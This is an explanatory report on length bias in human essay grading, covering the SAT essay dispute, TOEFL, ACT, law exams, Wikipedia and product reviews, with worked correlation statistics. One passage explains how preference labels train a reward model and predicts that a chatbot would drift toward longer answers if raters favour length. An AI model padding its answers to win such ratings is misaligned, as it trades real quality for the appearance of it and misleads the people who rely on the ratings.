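# Length Bias in Human Essay Grading, and What It Predicts for People Who Rate Chatbot Answers

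## How are essays graded, and what would count as a length bias?

Length bias in essay grading is the part of a reader's preference for longer writing that the quality of the writing does not justify. Researchers have known for decades that longer essays tend to receive higher marks on timed tests, and the pattern became a public controversy after the SAT, an American college admission test, added a short essay in 2005. The pattern alone does not establish a bias, because students who write more may also write better, and a reader who rewards the better essay will then reward the longer one even if they ignore length. The difference matters to students, testing companies, and now chatbot developers, who pay people to judge which of two answers is better and train their systems on those judgments.

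### One essay, from prompt to score

Large testing programmes handle essays in broadly similar ways. One example is the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which universities use to judge applicants whose first language is not English. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 essays that German and Swiss students of about 17 wrote in response to one TOEFL prompt, the statement or question that sets the topic. The prompt was a claim that a teacher's rapport with students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. Students had 30 minutes to argue both sides and then give their own opinion. The instructions set no target length but urged students to use as much of the time as possible. The essays ran from 41 to 727 words, with an average of 311. Specialists call this kind of task, in which students don't know the topic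 beforehand and have a short, fixed time to write, a timed impromptu essay.

Raters at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the TOEFL, then marked each essay from 0 to 5. They used a rubric, a written description of what each score level requires. Essays earned high marks for clear organisation, well-developed ideas, specific examples and accurate English, and word count was not a criterion.

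Phrases like "well developed" leave much to the rater's judgment. Livingston, in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, therefore says a rubric needs exemplars, also called anchor papers. These are real responses that show what a 5 or a 4 looks like, including some that barely earn the score or barely miss it. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes how ETS uses them to train raters. Raters study pre-scored responses and the reasons for each score, practise on more of them, and compare their marks with the experts' marks. They then take a calibration test. A rater who fails it twice cannot score during that shift, and those who pass must recalibrate at the start of every later shift. During scoring, an experienced leader rereads a random sample of each rater's work. Leaders also mix in essays with known scores, which raters can't distinguish from the others.

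Two raters read each TOEFL essay independently. When their marks differed by one point, ETS used the average, and when they differed by two or more, a third rater read the essay. ACT, which runs another American admission test, has two readers mark each handwritten essay from 1 to 6 on four qualities and adds their marks together. A third reader is used if the two are more than one point apart. (Most ACT essays written online now go to scoring software.) *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) gives figures for 5,128 ACT essays from 2020 and 2021. On the quality of the ideas and analysis, the two human raters gave the same mark to 68.0% of essays and marks one point apart to another 31.3%, so fewer than one essay in a hundred needed a third reader on that mark. ACT's standard for this inter-rater agreement is 60% identical marks and 95% within a point.

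High agreement between raters is evidence against some errors, but McClellan points out that two raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way. A preference for long essays is one such error. If both raters have it, they both give long essays higher marks and still agree. The hidden check essays wouldn't reveal the bias either if the experts who scored them shared it.

### Holistic and analytic scores

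The TOEFL mark is a holistic score, meaning one mark for the whole essay after a single, fairly quick reading. In *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, a history of the method, Haswell and Elliot (2019) use the term only if there are also at least two independent ratings. Troy University's *Guide to Holistic Scoring* tells graders to read quickly for an impression of the whole paper, score it immediately, and not reread or analyse it. It also tells them not to judge a paper by its length, since some short papers are good and some long ones are poor. The warning suggests that graders are sometimes tempted to do so.

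Analytic scoring replaces the single mark with a separate mark for each quality. ACT uses four: ideas and analysis, development and support, organisation, and language use. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, used six on 930 TOEFL essays: development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and usage, and mechanics such as spelling. Separate marks are more useful to students, particularly those still learning English, who may have a wide vocabulary but shaky grammar.

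Which method is more consistent depends on what the rater has to judge. Livingston reports that analytic marks generally vary less from one scorer to another, but that holds best where a rubric can list features that are either present or absent, such as the correct equation in a mathematics answer. Good writing is hard to break down like that, so tests of writing have mostly relied on holistic scores. Giving six marks also takes longer than giving one, and the separate marks often rise and fall together, which makes the extra work look redundant. Lee and colleagues traced much of this overlap in their own essays to essay length, so marking six features separately did not remove the influence of length.

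### Why the tests settled on one short essay

Readers without a common standard disagree widely. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by first-year college students to 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The researchers deliberately left the grading uncontrolled to expose disagreement, so this is close to a worst case, but it does show the problem testing programmes faced.

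Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* describes an early twentieth-century College Board examination that offered a choice of topics and allowed an hour for about 350 words. Its reliability, the consistency of its scores between readers, was extremely low. According to Perelman, test designers got readers to agree after the Second World War by setting a single prompt, having readers apply a holistic scale with a rubric, and severely cutting the writing time. These changes would make agreement easier because readers no longer have to compare essays on different subjects, and a short essay gives them less to disagree about.

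It also made essays practical at scale. In December 1963 the College Board set a 20-minute essay for about 80,000 candidates, and 145 readers graded them all in a week. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) reports a reliability of .41 for a single reading, where 1 is perfect consistency, and .577 for two readings added together. On the last day the single-reading figure fell to .26, probably because tired readers had become less careful. Adding two readings helps because the readers' individual quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove a preference they share.

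A single short essay, written on one topic on one day, is a thin sample of what a student can do. Haswell and Elliot recount that Diederich, who then ran writing examinations at the University of Chicago, warned in 1946 that a quarter of students there got a different score when they wrote a second essay three weeks later. Chicago responded by giving students six hours to write two essays. The 1966 College Board study that did much to win acceptance for quick holistic scoring in the United States collected five essays from each student and had five readers score each essay. Operational tests have rarely used nearly as many essays or readers.

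Perelman, a long-standing critic of these tests, argues that testers pursued reliability at the expense of validity, which is whether a score measures what it claims to measure. He also argues that much of the agreement between readers of short impromptu essays comes from essay length. The evidence for this is largely correlational.

### Correlation and shared variance

A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. At 1, both rise together exactly along a line. At 0, they have no straight-line relation, and at −1, one falls exactly along a line as the other rises. Five invented essays are enough to show the arithmetic.

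| Essay | Words | Score | Score predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 250 | 4 | 2.4 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | 350 | 2 | 3.6 |
| E | 400 | 5 | 4.2 |

The average essay has 300 words and a score of 3. To calculate *r*, we first multiply each essay's distance from the average length by its distance from the average score. Essay A is 100 words and 2 points below average, which gives +200. Essay B is 50 words below average but 1 point above, which gives −50. The five products add up to 300. Next, we multiply the sum of the squared distances in words (25,000) by the sum of the squared distances in score (10), which gives 250,000, and take the square root, 500. Dividing 300 by 500 puts the result on the standard scale, so *r* = 0.6.

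Shared variance is the square of the correlation, here 0.36. The last column of the table gives the best straight-line guess at each score from word count alone. The squared distances of the real scores from their average add up to 10, and those of the guesses add up to 3.6, so word count can statistically account for 36% of the variation in scores. The other 64% comes from essays whose scores differ from the guesses, such as B, which is short but good, and D, which is longer but weaker.

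Real tests give similar figures. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed studies of length and quality in written test answers. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues' summary, most of those studies found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, which is a shared variance of 25% to 49%. The same 0.6 would appear if readers ignored length completely and better writers wrote more, so the shared variance doesn't show how much of the mark readers award for length.

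### Two readings of the link

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. An influence on the score is construct-relevant if it is part of that ability and construct-irrelevant if it is not. Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the test. Spelling is relevant in a test of written English but not when the mark is supposed to reflect only a student's grasp of history, and neat handwriting is irrelevant in both cases.

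It is harder to say whether length should count toward a grade. One view, which Fleckenstein and colleagues call the "appropriate heuristic" assumption, is that length is a fair sign of quality. An argument with reasons, examples and a reply to the other side rarely fits in 90 words. Fluency, the ability to write a good deal of sensible prose in half an hour, may also be part of what the test is meant to measure, most plausibly when the student is writing in a foreign language. The opposing view, the "judgment bias" assumption, is that length influences raters more than the skills being tested can justify.

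A simple model makes the disagreement precise:

score = *a* × quality + *b* × length + chance

Here "quality" covers everything the test is meant to measure, including fluency if that is part of it. If length is only a fair sign of quality, *b* is zero, and long essays score well because they tend to be better. If raters are biased toward length, *b* is above zero, and the longer of two equally good essays gets the higher mark. Most of the link between length and scores could be fair even if there is also a modest bias. The answer may also depend on the task, since a reader who rightly expects a developed argument in an essay would find the same fullness tiresome in an e-mail.

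The obvious test for length bias is to hold quality constant and see whether length still affects grades. Researchers can do this statistically, using separate evidence of each student's ability. Fleckenstein and colleagues had English grades, reading and listening test scores, and students' opinions of their own writing. If length predicts little after controlling for these measures, it is more likely to be a fair sign of quality. If it still predicts a lot, bias becomes more likely but not certain, because a listening test doesn't capture everything that makes an essay good. Some of the apparent effect of length may come from a skill the measures miss, such as developing an argument.

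Experiments give better evidence of whether length itself affects marks. Ideally, readers would mark essays on the same topic that differ only in length, but such essays are hard to make. Cutting sentences may remove an argument, and adding them may introduce an example that deserves credit. Adding padding, meaning extra words with no extra content, comes closest to changing length alone. Alternatively, researchers can take real essays of different lengths that expert raters gave the same mark and show them to new readers. Fleckenstein and colleagues used this design and acknowledge a problem with it. If the experts overrated long essays, a long essay with a 3 is weaker than a short essay with a 3, and a fair reader should mark it lower.

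The same test applies to chatbots, except that raters compare answers instead of marking them. A crowdworker, who does small paid tasks online, reads a question and two chatbot answers and records which is better, producing a preference label. Developers use large numbers of these labels to train a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and produces a single number, so that the answer people chose tends to get the higher number. In the usual version, if two answers have the numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about an 88% chance. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high numbers. Length bias would mean that people choose the longer of two equally good answers more than half the time. A reward model trained on their labels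 would then give higher numbers to answers for being longer, and the chatbot would drift towards longer answers.

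## What did the dispute over the SAT essay show?

The dispute began with 54 sample essays and led the College Board, which runs the SAT, to analyse 2,820 real ones. The SAT's new writing section, which students first took in March 2005, combined 49 multiple-choice questions with a 25-minute essay. The prompt gave a short passage about a general issue, and students had to develop a point of view on the issue with reasons and examples. As on the ACT, two readers each marked the essay from 1 to 6, for a total between 2 and 12. Winerip (2005) reported in a New York Times article, *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, that readers were told to read each essay only once and spend two to three minutes on it.

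### Perelman's word counts

Les Perelman was then one of the directors of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At a conference panel on the new test that March, he got the impression that longer essays received higher scores whatever the student wrote. A College Board representative told him he was jumping to conclusions. Perelman then counted the words in the panel's sample essays and put the counts in a spreadsheet.

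Over the next few weeks Perelman studied every scored sample that the College Board had made public: 15 in *ScoreWrite*, a booklet for high schools, 23 on the College Board's website, and 16 anchor papers used to train the readers. The shortest samples, typically about 100 words, had the lowest score, 1. The longest, about 400 words, had a 6, and in between the scores rose almost steadily with length. He told Winerip that anyone who graded the samples by length, without reading them, would be "right over 90 percent of the time".

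Perelman also demonstrated this to Winerip, who held up an essay too far away to read. Perelman correctly guessed that it had scored a 4. Salon's *Testing, testing* (2005) reports that he guessed ten out of ten sample scores from length alone. By then he had studied all the public samples, so those ten may not have been new to him. His first guesses are more persuasive. In a radio interview, Connecticut Public's *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay*, he recalled reaching some samples with no scores on them and realising he could score them before reading them.

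Perelman also objected that readers overlooked factual errors. One sample essay with a perfect 6 put the attack on Fort Sumter, which opened the American Civil War, in late 1862 instead of early 1861. The instructions in the official guide were to score the writing and not "the correctness of facts". A College Board test specialist told Winerip that anxious students write badly, and that the Board didn't want them to stop over a missing date. Under this rule, a student could lengthen an essay with invented details without losing points for errors. Perelman said he would advise students to write as much as possible and include lots of facts, even made-up ones. In *New SAT*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, he argued that the test rewarded wordiness, citing a verbose essay about secrecy that had also received a 6.

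Students soon heard about his findings. Emily Rackleff, a high-school student in Oregon, took the SAT on 7 May, three days after Winerip's article came out. She told Salon that she and others had heard about the "MIT study" on the way to the test, "so we all tried to write as much as possible".

### A 90% hit rate is not a 90% correlation

Perelman's "over 90 percent" is the share of essays for which a guess from length matches the real score, but people sometimes repeat it as a correlation. *How Does SAT Essay Length Affect Your Score?*, a guide from the test-preparation company PrepScholar, says that he found "a nearly 90% correlation" in the 54 samples. He gave no correlation coefficient in his 2005 interviews, although he said on the radio that the correlation was the highest he had ever seen in test data.

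A correlation of .90 between length and score can be a much weaker link than guessing 90% of scores correctly from length. Suppose the samples were spread evenly over the six scores, length correlated with score at .90, and the errors followed a bell curve. The best straight-line guess from length, rounded to a whole score, would then be exactly right only about half the time. Guesses that were right 90% of the time and one point off otherwise would correlate with the real scores at about .98. The misreported figure therefore makes the link in the samples sound weaker than Perelman's claim implies.

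However, a high hit rate doesn't always mean a strong correlation. If nine essays in ten received a 4, someone who guessed 4 every time would be right 90% of the time without looking at length. A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the scores are spread, which is also a reason to be careful about applying Perelman's figure to the essays students wrote on test day.

### The College Board's analysis of real essays

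In 2007 the College Board published its own analysis, *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw. They studied 2,820 essays on six prompts from the first three sittings of the new test, in March, May and June 2005. The researchers sampled the main ethnic and language groups in about the same proportions as among all test-takers, but included extra essays from some groups to make their averages more precise.

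Temporary staff counted the words by hand. The essays averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 81.5. Total scores averaged 7.1 out of 12, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Word count and score correlated at .62, so length could statistically account for 39% of the variation in scores. The correlation ranged from .57 to .68 across the six prompts. Across groups of students, it ranged from .59 for Black and Hispanic students to .65 for male and Asian students, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

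These figures imply that an extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points on the 12-point scale. But length explained only part of the variation in scores. Guessing the average score for every essay would typically miss by about 1.7 points, and guessing from the word count would typically miss by about 1.4. If the misses followed a bell curve, guesses from the word count would match the exact score for fewer than a third of the essays and come within a point for nearly three quarters.

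The hand counts were imperfect. A second person recounted about a tenth of the essays, and the two counts were within two words of each other 77% of the time and within 50 words 94% of the time. Random counting errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation was probably slightly above .62.

Kobrin and colleagues concluded that the correlation was "not nearly as high" as critics had claimed. They were comparing a correlation with Perelman's hit rate, which is a different measure, but their conclusion holds for real essays because a 90% hit rate would require a much stronger correlation than .62. Still, .62 is a strong correlation for a feature that the scoring criteria don't mention. The researchers also noted that earlier studies had found an average in the .60s, so the SAT essay was typical.

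The researchers also recorded whether students wrote in the first person and how many paragraphs they used. Critics had accused the test of rewarding the five-paragraph essay, a school formula with an introduction, three supporting points and a conclusion. Essays with five paragraphs had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for essays with one. But essays with more paragraphs also tended to have more words, and paragraph count added almost nothing to the prediction of scores once the analysis included word count. First-person essays averaged 6.9 and the others 7.3. All the recorded features together accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, only three percentage points more than word count alone.

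Length mattered less for the writing section as a whole. The essay counted for a quarter of that score and the multiple-choice questions for the rest. Word count correlated with the combined score at .42, which means the two shared about 18% of their variance.

### Why the samples showed a tighter link

One likely reason is that sample essays have to illustrate every score, from 1 to 6, while most real essays land near the middle. No one in the dispute tested this explanation, but the College Board's figures make it possible to estimate how much it could matter. If the samples were spread evenly over the six levels, their standard deviation on the 12-point scale would be about 3.4, twice that of the real scores. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect when the spread of scores grows by a factor *U* and nothing else changes:

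new *r* = *rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²)

With *r* = .62 and *U* = 2, the result is about .85. The wider spread could therefore account for much of the difference, though it would not be enough to produce a 90% hit rate.

How people choose samples probably accounts for much of the rest. A sample has to show clearly what a 2 or a 5 looks like, so a long but rambling essay or a short but excellent one is an awkward choice. College Board officials gave some direct evidence of this when they told Winerip that readers did reward good short essays, but that the Board had made a mistake by not releasing any as samples. They promised to change that.

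The samples seem to have given a fair picture of the average trend. In the real essays, each additional point went with about 30 more words on average. If that trend is a straight line, essays with the lowest total of 2 would average about 140 words and those with a perfect 12 about 435. Perelman's samples ran from about 100 to about 400 words, nearly the same range. But they left out the many real essays that scored well above or below the average for their length.

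Readers learned the scoring standard from the 16 anchor papers, and Perelman's count shows that the best of these were nearly always the longest. A reader trained on them could come to expect a top essay to be long, even if nobody mentioned length, but the count doesn't show whether this happened.

### The second page

Some students believed that reaching the second page of the answer sheet would raise their score by making the essay look long. Kobrin and colleagues found that the 84% of essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points, while the rest averaged 5.3. The gap was 1.19 standard deviations, which is very large.

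Most of this gap reflects word count. When the researchers held word count constant, the averages became 7.2 and 6.5, and the effect size fell to .40. The adjusted averages in effect compare essays of equal word count, some of which ran on to the second page because of larger handwriting or wider spacing. If readers gave those essays higher scores, they were responding to how long an essay looked, which is hard to defend as part of writing ability.

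There are other possible explanations for the remaining 0.7 points. Because the hand counts contained errors, the adjustment could not remove all of the influence of word count. The adjustment also assumes that each extra word is worth the same at every length. If scores drop more sharply among very short essays, which seldom reach the second page, some of that drop would look like an effect of not reaching it. Small, cramped handwriting may also be harder to read. Across the whole sample, reaching the second page explained only about 1.5% of the variation in scores beyond what word count explained.

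### The College Board's defence

The College Board did not deny that longer essays scored higher. It argued that students need a certain number of words to develop a point of view, and that readers were supposed to reward development. Chiara Coletti, a College Board vice president, told Salon that some long essays never develop a point of view and some short ones accomplish a great deal, but that both are rare. She trusted the readers, who were teachers trained in scoring, to tell the difference.

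Kobrin and colleagues offered two essays as evidence that a high score did not require great length. One of 220 words received 11 points out of 12, and one of 329 words received a perfect 12. Length alone would predict a score of about 6.2 for the 220-word essay, nearly five points below its actual score. This shows that readers could recognise quality in a short essay, but not that they ignored length, because a reader with a modest preference for longer essays would still give a high mark to a short one that was good enough. Predictions based on length were typically off by 1.4 points, so an error of nearly five points is extremely unusual, which fits Coletti's remark that excellent short essays are rare.

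The claim that students need words to develop their ideas is most plausible for very short essays. It is less plausible for longer ones, where another 100 words might add a new reason or only repeat an old one. The College Board's data can't show which happened, because the researchers recorded essay length but had no measure of how well students developed their ideas other than the readers' scores.

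Kobrin and colleagues recognised that their study could not settle the matter and proposed an experiment with specially written essays that used the same examples and differed only in length. The College Board instead planned to use the second phase of its research to examine more features of real essays, such as the kinds of evidence students used and whether five-paragraph essays followed the formula. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Kobrin's team as further evidence that scores track length even when the rubric leaves it out, and they responded to the call for an experiment with their 2020 study.

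### A student's survey

The controversy returned in 2010, when Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old at Stuyvesant High School in New York, took the SAT twice. He thought his second essay was worse than his first, and he later found a factual error in it, but it was longer and got a higher score. According to ABC News' *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* (2010), he then asked other students at his school how many lines they had written and what they had scored. In the 115 replies, longer essays almost always had higher scores.

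Beckman said that the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was 10⁻¹⁸. This rules out chance but doesn't show what caused the correlation. If he used the standard test, a probability that small in a sample of 115 implies a correlation of about .7, somewhat above the College Board's .62. His data were much weaker than the College Board's, though, because students reported their own line counts and scores, all of them attended one highly selective school, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. Line counts also measure length less accurately than word counts, because large handwriting fills more lines.

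His more interesting comparison was between two essays by the same student. Some of his schoolmates had taken the SAT more than once, and each had scored at least as high on the longer essay as on the shorter one. This answers the objection that able students write more, if their ability stayed the same between sittings. But a student may improve with practice, or find the second topic easier, and so write an essay that is both longer and better. ABC News did not report how many students were in this group, so the result may rest on only a few.

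The College Board replied that longer essays often make more nuanced and persuasive arguments. It added that, based on more than 150,000 students, the writing section predicted success in college better than any other section of the SAT. *SAT-W* (2010), a post on a higher-education blog, pointed out that this reply did not deny the influence of length. The post also suggested that essay length might partly measure how long a student sticks to a task, and that persistence helps in college. In that case, a score could predict college grades well and still reward something other than good writing.

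The predictive claim was also narrower than it sounded. When the College Board announced a revision of the writing test in 2014, it said the 2005 version had not added much to the predictive power of the SAT as a whole, Inside Higher Ed reported. A section can be the best single predictor and still add little if the other sections and a student's school grades already provide most of the same information.

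Perelman later combined Beckman's unpublished results with data from the College Board and from his own tests at MIT. He estimated that length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores on 25-minute essays, and for less when students have more time. The low end of that range nearly matches the College Board's 39%, so by then the two sides agreed much more about the strength of the link than about its cause.

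## Does the link hold on other tests and for other kinds of text?

The SAT's correlation of .62 is typical of the studies in Powers's 2005 review, most of which found correlations between .50 and .70. That review was selective and dealt mainly with essays on tests of writing skill. Studies of other tasks have found much weaker links, or links that disappear above a certain length, and these exceptions give some clues about where the link comes from.

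### Language tests and mathematics answers

The link also holds on tests for people writing in a foreign language. Crossley, Kyle and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1985 and 1999, which found that higher-rated essays by second-language writers contained more words (*Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency*, 2014). Other studies they cite found that the better essays also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary. A learner who struggles to find words will write fewer of them in half an hour, so length is probably a better guide to ability on these tests than on tests for native speakers.

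Mathematics is a useful contrast because someone checking whether a student understands algebra has little reason to reward fluent prose. In *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features*, Condor (2024) analysed 7,065 written answers by 558 students to 31 algebra questions. Subject experts had rated each answer from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4, depending on the question, using rubrics that concerned only content. Condor tried to predict the ratings from features that should not have mattered, including word count and the number of grammar and spelling mistakes. As a rough check on content, the model also included whether an answer contained any of the five three-word phrases most common in the top-rated answers to that question.

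On average, answers were rated 0.010 points higher for each extra word, or about half a point higher for every 50 words. Answers that used one of the common phrases were rated 0.71 points higher, about the same difference as 70 extra words. The effect of length varied a lot between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.012, larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, longer answers would have received lower ratings on about one question in five.

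Condor did not publish a simple correlation, but the statistics for a version of the model with a single length effect for all questions imply a correlation of roughly .2 after controlling for grammar and the common phrases. The simple correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because a longer answer is more likely to include one of the phrases, and controlling for the phrases removes that part of the link. Even so, the link looks much weaker than the one for essays. Condor also cautions that the results don't show that raters responded to length. A student who explains why a line has a constant slope needs more words than one who only states that it does, and a search for five phrases would often miss the difference.

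### Does more writing time weaken the link?

Perelman argues that length becomes the main influence on scores on tests like the SAT because students have very little time to write about something they may hardly have thought about before. He estimates that length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. These shares correspond to correlations of about .63 to .77, about .45, and at most .32, respectively. Perelman calls the decline exponential, although three time limits are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

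The idea is plausible because a student who can't think of a second reason within 25 minutes will hand in a short essay. Given three days, nearly everyone can find enough to say, so the essays will differ more in how good the reasons are and how carefully students revised them.

However, the effect of time is hard to isolate in Perelman's figures, because the writers, topics and readers all differed between the College Board's data, Beckman's survey and Perelman's own tests at MIT. MIT students are highly selected, so their essays probably vary less in quality than a national sample would, and that alone tends to lower a correlation. Students with more time also often know more about the subject, which Perelman himself says weakens the link.

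Powers and Fowles (1996), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, used a better design for this purpose. The GRE is an American test for admission to graduate study. About 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60, and scored higher on average with the extra time. Because the same people wrote both sets of essays, comparing the correlation between length and score in each set would be a fair test of Perelman's claim, but only over a small part of the range from 25 minutes to 72 hours.

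### What a word limit does to a correlation

Perelman also cites a 1990 study by Norton of essays that first-year psychology students wrote for a university course. The 98 students had no time limit but could write at most 1,250 words. Length and grade shared only 1.7% of their variance, which is a correlation of about .13. Perelman takes this as support for his view that length matters much less when students write about something they know.

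The word limit is another possible explanation. The correlation between length and grade depends partly on how much the essays differ in length. If nearly everyone hands in between 1,100 and 1,250 words, length can't account for much of the variation in grades, even if markers give as much credit for each extra word as they would without a limit. Statisticians call this range restriction.

The formula that estimated the effect of a wider spread of scores in the SAT samples also works for a narrower spread of lengths. Suppose that essays with no limit would show the SAT's correlation of .62, and that the limit reduces the standard deviation of their lengths to a sixth of what it would have been. The new correlation is

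(.62 × 1/6) / √(1 − .62² + .62² × (1/6)²) = .13

which is the same as Norton's. To see whether such a large reduction is realistic, we can borrow the spread of the SAT essays, whose standard deviation was about 28% of their average length. For essays of around 1,250 words, that would be about 350 words, and a sixth of it is a little under 60. Coursework essays would have to cluster very tightly around the limit to have so small a spread. But even a standard deviation of 120 words would bring the correlation down to about .26, so range restriction could easily account for most of the gap between Norton's result and the SAT's.

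A word limit also changes how people write. Students with a lot to say have to compress it or leave some out, while those with less to say can spread it over the same 1,250 words. Length then becomes a poor guide to how much an essay contains, whatever the marker thinks of long essays. The measured correlation of .13 is also imprecise, because with 98 essays the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about .3.

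Perelman points out that most academic and professional writing tasks specify a length, and says that in his experience the longer papers within the specified range are usually no better than the shorter ones. This is a good reason not to expect the SAT's correlation between length and score in ordinary coursework. It is weaker evidence that markers don't prefer longer papers, because a moderate preference would be hard to detect when the papers are all of similar length.

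### Law exams

Law exams are a good check on the role of time because they last for hours and students have spent a whole course studying the subject. First-year exams typically describe a series of events and ask students to identify and analyse the legal problems in it. Each problem takes some space to discuss, so a longer answer may well deserve more points.

Augustine-Adams, Hendrix and Rasband (2001), in *Pen or Printer*, studied 2,588 exams by about 310 first-year law students at Brigham Young University, mainly to find out whether typing gave students an advantage over handwriting. After they allowed for admission-test scores, earlier grades and several other differences, typed exams averaged 3.18 on a four-point scale and handwritten ones 3.07. The exam software also recorded the number of characters in each typed exam. Each extra 1,000 characters was associated with 0.021 more grade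 points, so an exam of 30,000 characters would on average score about 0.3 points higher than one of 15,000. Because most grades in a class were close together, raising a grade average by 0.1 could move a student from 73rd to 53rd place out of 148.

The margin of error published for this trend implies a correlation of only about .25. Combining exams from more than 30 classes probably lowered it. The school required the same median grade in every first-year course, so if one professor's exam called for longer answers, everyone in the class wrote more but the median grade stayed the same. The correlation within a single class could have been considerably higher.

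It is unclear how much of typing's advantage came from length. The gap of 0.11 is about what you would expect from 5,000 extra characters, but Augustine-Adams and colleagues did not count the characters in handwritten exams, and typed exams are also easier to read. They noticed exceptions to the link between length and grades, particularly where students had pasted the same passage into their answers more than once. Graders apparently didn't reward extra length when it was obviously empty. Even so, the researchers, two of whom taught at the law school, wrote that they would reconsider whether their own exams rewarded length too much.

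Augustine-Adams and Rasband later wrote a working paper, "Speed Matters", with the statistician Candace Berrett. According to Reeves, in *The Longer the Answer, The Higher The Law Exam Grade*, they examined more than 5,000 exam results from 839 students at the same school over six years. On a three-hour exam, an extra 923 words went with a rise in grade from 3.3 to 3.4. The earlier study would predict nearly the same rise, 0.12, assuming about six characters per word, including spaces.

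Students with better admission-test scores and undergraduate grades also did better than classmates who wrote answers of the same length, so content mattered too. The researchers suspected that faster typists might simply write more, but they reported that the link "holds independent of a student's typing speed", in a summary quoted in Above the Law's *Final Exam Advice for 1Ls* (2016). They suggested instead that students who read and analyse quickly have more time left to write. In that case, length would partly measure speed of thought, and it is debatable whether a law exam should reward that. Graders may also play a part. Reeves reports one researcher's comment that it is hard for a professor to give no extra points for three or four more pages. ABA Journal's *Is verbosity rewarded in law school?* contrasted the grades with legal practice, where judges tend to dislike wordy court filings.

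Eugene Volokh, a law professor, found a much stronger link in one of his own classes and published the figures on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. His 81 students had four hours for an open-book exam with 13 multiple-choice questions and one long essay, which counted for two thirds of the grade. The median essay ran to about 3,750 words. Essay word count correlated at .60 with the total exam score but at only .12 with the multiple-choice part, so the essay score must have produced nearly all of the link.

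The correlation of .60 is a problem for the idea that writing time determines the strength of the link. It means a shared variance of 36%, well above Perelman's 20% for a single hour, even though these students had four hours and knew the subject. This is only one class, but the result suggests that the amount of time matters less than whether it is enough for students to write down everything they have to say. Four hours may be too short for a long issue-spotting question, just as 25 minutes is too short for an argument about an unfamiliar topic.

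Volokh then sorted the exams by length and recalculated the correlation repeatedly, each time leaving out the shortest remaining exam. The correlation fell steadily, and among exams longer than the median it was about zero. Some of this drop is range restriction, since the longer half of a class varies less in length than the whole class. But if lengths followed a bell curve and the trend were equally steep throughout, the correlation in the longer half would still be about .41. In a group of 40 exams, chance alone would rarely reduce that correlation to zero, so scores probably do level off as exams get longer. For the essay score alone, the link disappeared somewhat later, after about the 50th shortest exam. Volokh attributes the difference to students who spent extra time on the essay and so had less time for the multiple-choice questions, which held down their total scores.

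A link between length and grades that flattens out fits the view that an answer needs a certain length to cover the main issues, after which more words add little. It fits less well with the view that graders give a fixed amount of credit for every extra page. Volokh doubted that students could use the finding, because they can't know the median length while writing and because making an answer longer for its own sake is unlikely to improve it.

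### Wikipedia articles, product reviews and answers to questions

Before chatbots, websites had collected very large numbers of human judgments about text. The judges were volunteers and customers instead of trained raters, and usually had no rubric.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors review articles and give the best ones "featured" status. *Size matters* (Blumenstock, 2008) compared all the featured articles with 9,513 articles chosen at random. Classifying articles as featured if they had more than 2,000 words was right 96.3% of the time. But the sample had about six ordinary articles for every featured one, so classifying every article as ordinary would have been right about 86% of the time.

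Lipka and Stein, in *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia*, tested how well word count separates featured articles from ordinary ones, using equal numbers of each, all longer than 800 words. The link remained strong: word count was right 79% of the time for 360 biology articles and 89% of the time for 400 history articles, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much less useful among articles of 1,500 to 2,500 words, where lengths varied less. A program that looked at which three-character sequences an article contained, which reflect writing style, was right 96% of the time in biology and 92% in history.

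Blumenstock concluded only that "long articles are featured, and featured articles are long". Featured articles are supposed to be comprehensive as well as well written, so some of this link is deliberate. Editors who want an article featured also have a reason to expand it first.

Online shops ask customers whether a review was helpful. Mudambi and Schuff (2010), in *What Makes a Helpful Review*, analysed 1,587 Amazon reviews of six products and found that customers rated longer, more detailed reviews as more helpful. The effect was greater for search goods, such as printers, whose qualities a buyer can look up before buying, than for experience goods, such as music albums, which people have to try. More detail about a printer's speed and running costs helps most buyers, while a long account of someone else's taste in music may not. A later analysis of 568,454 Amazon reviews, *Revisiting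 Review Depth in Search for Helpful Online Reviews*, found that the effect of length also depended on how readable a review was and whether it gave arguments on both sides.

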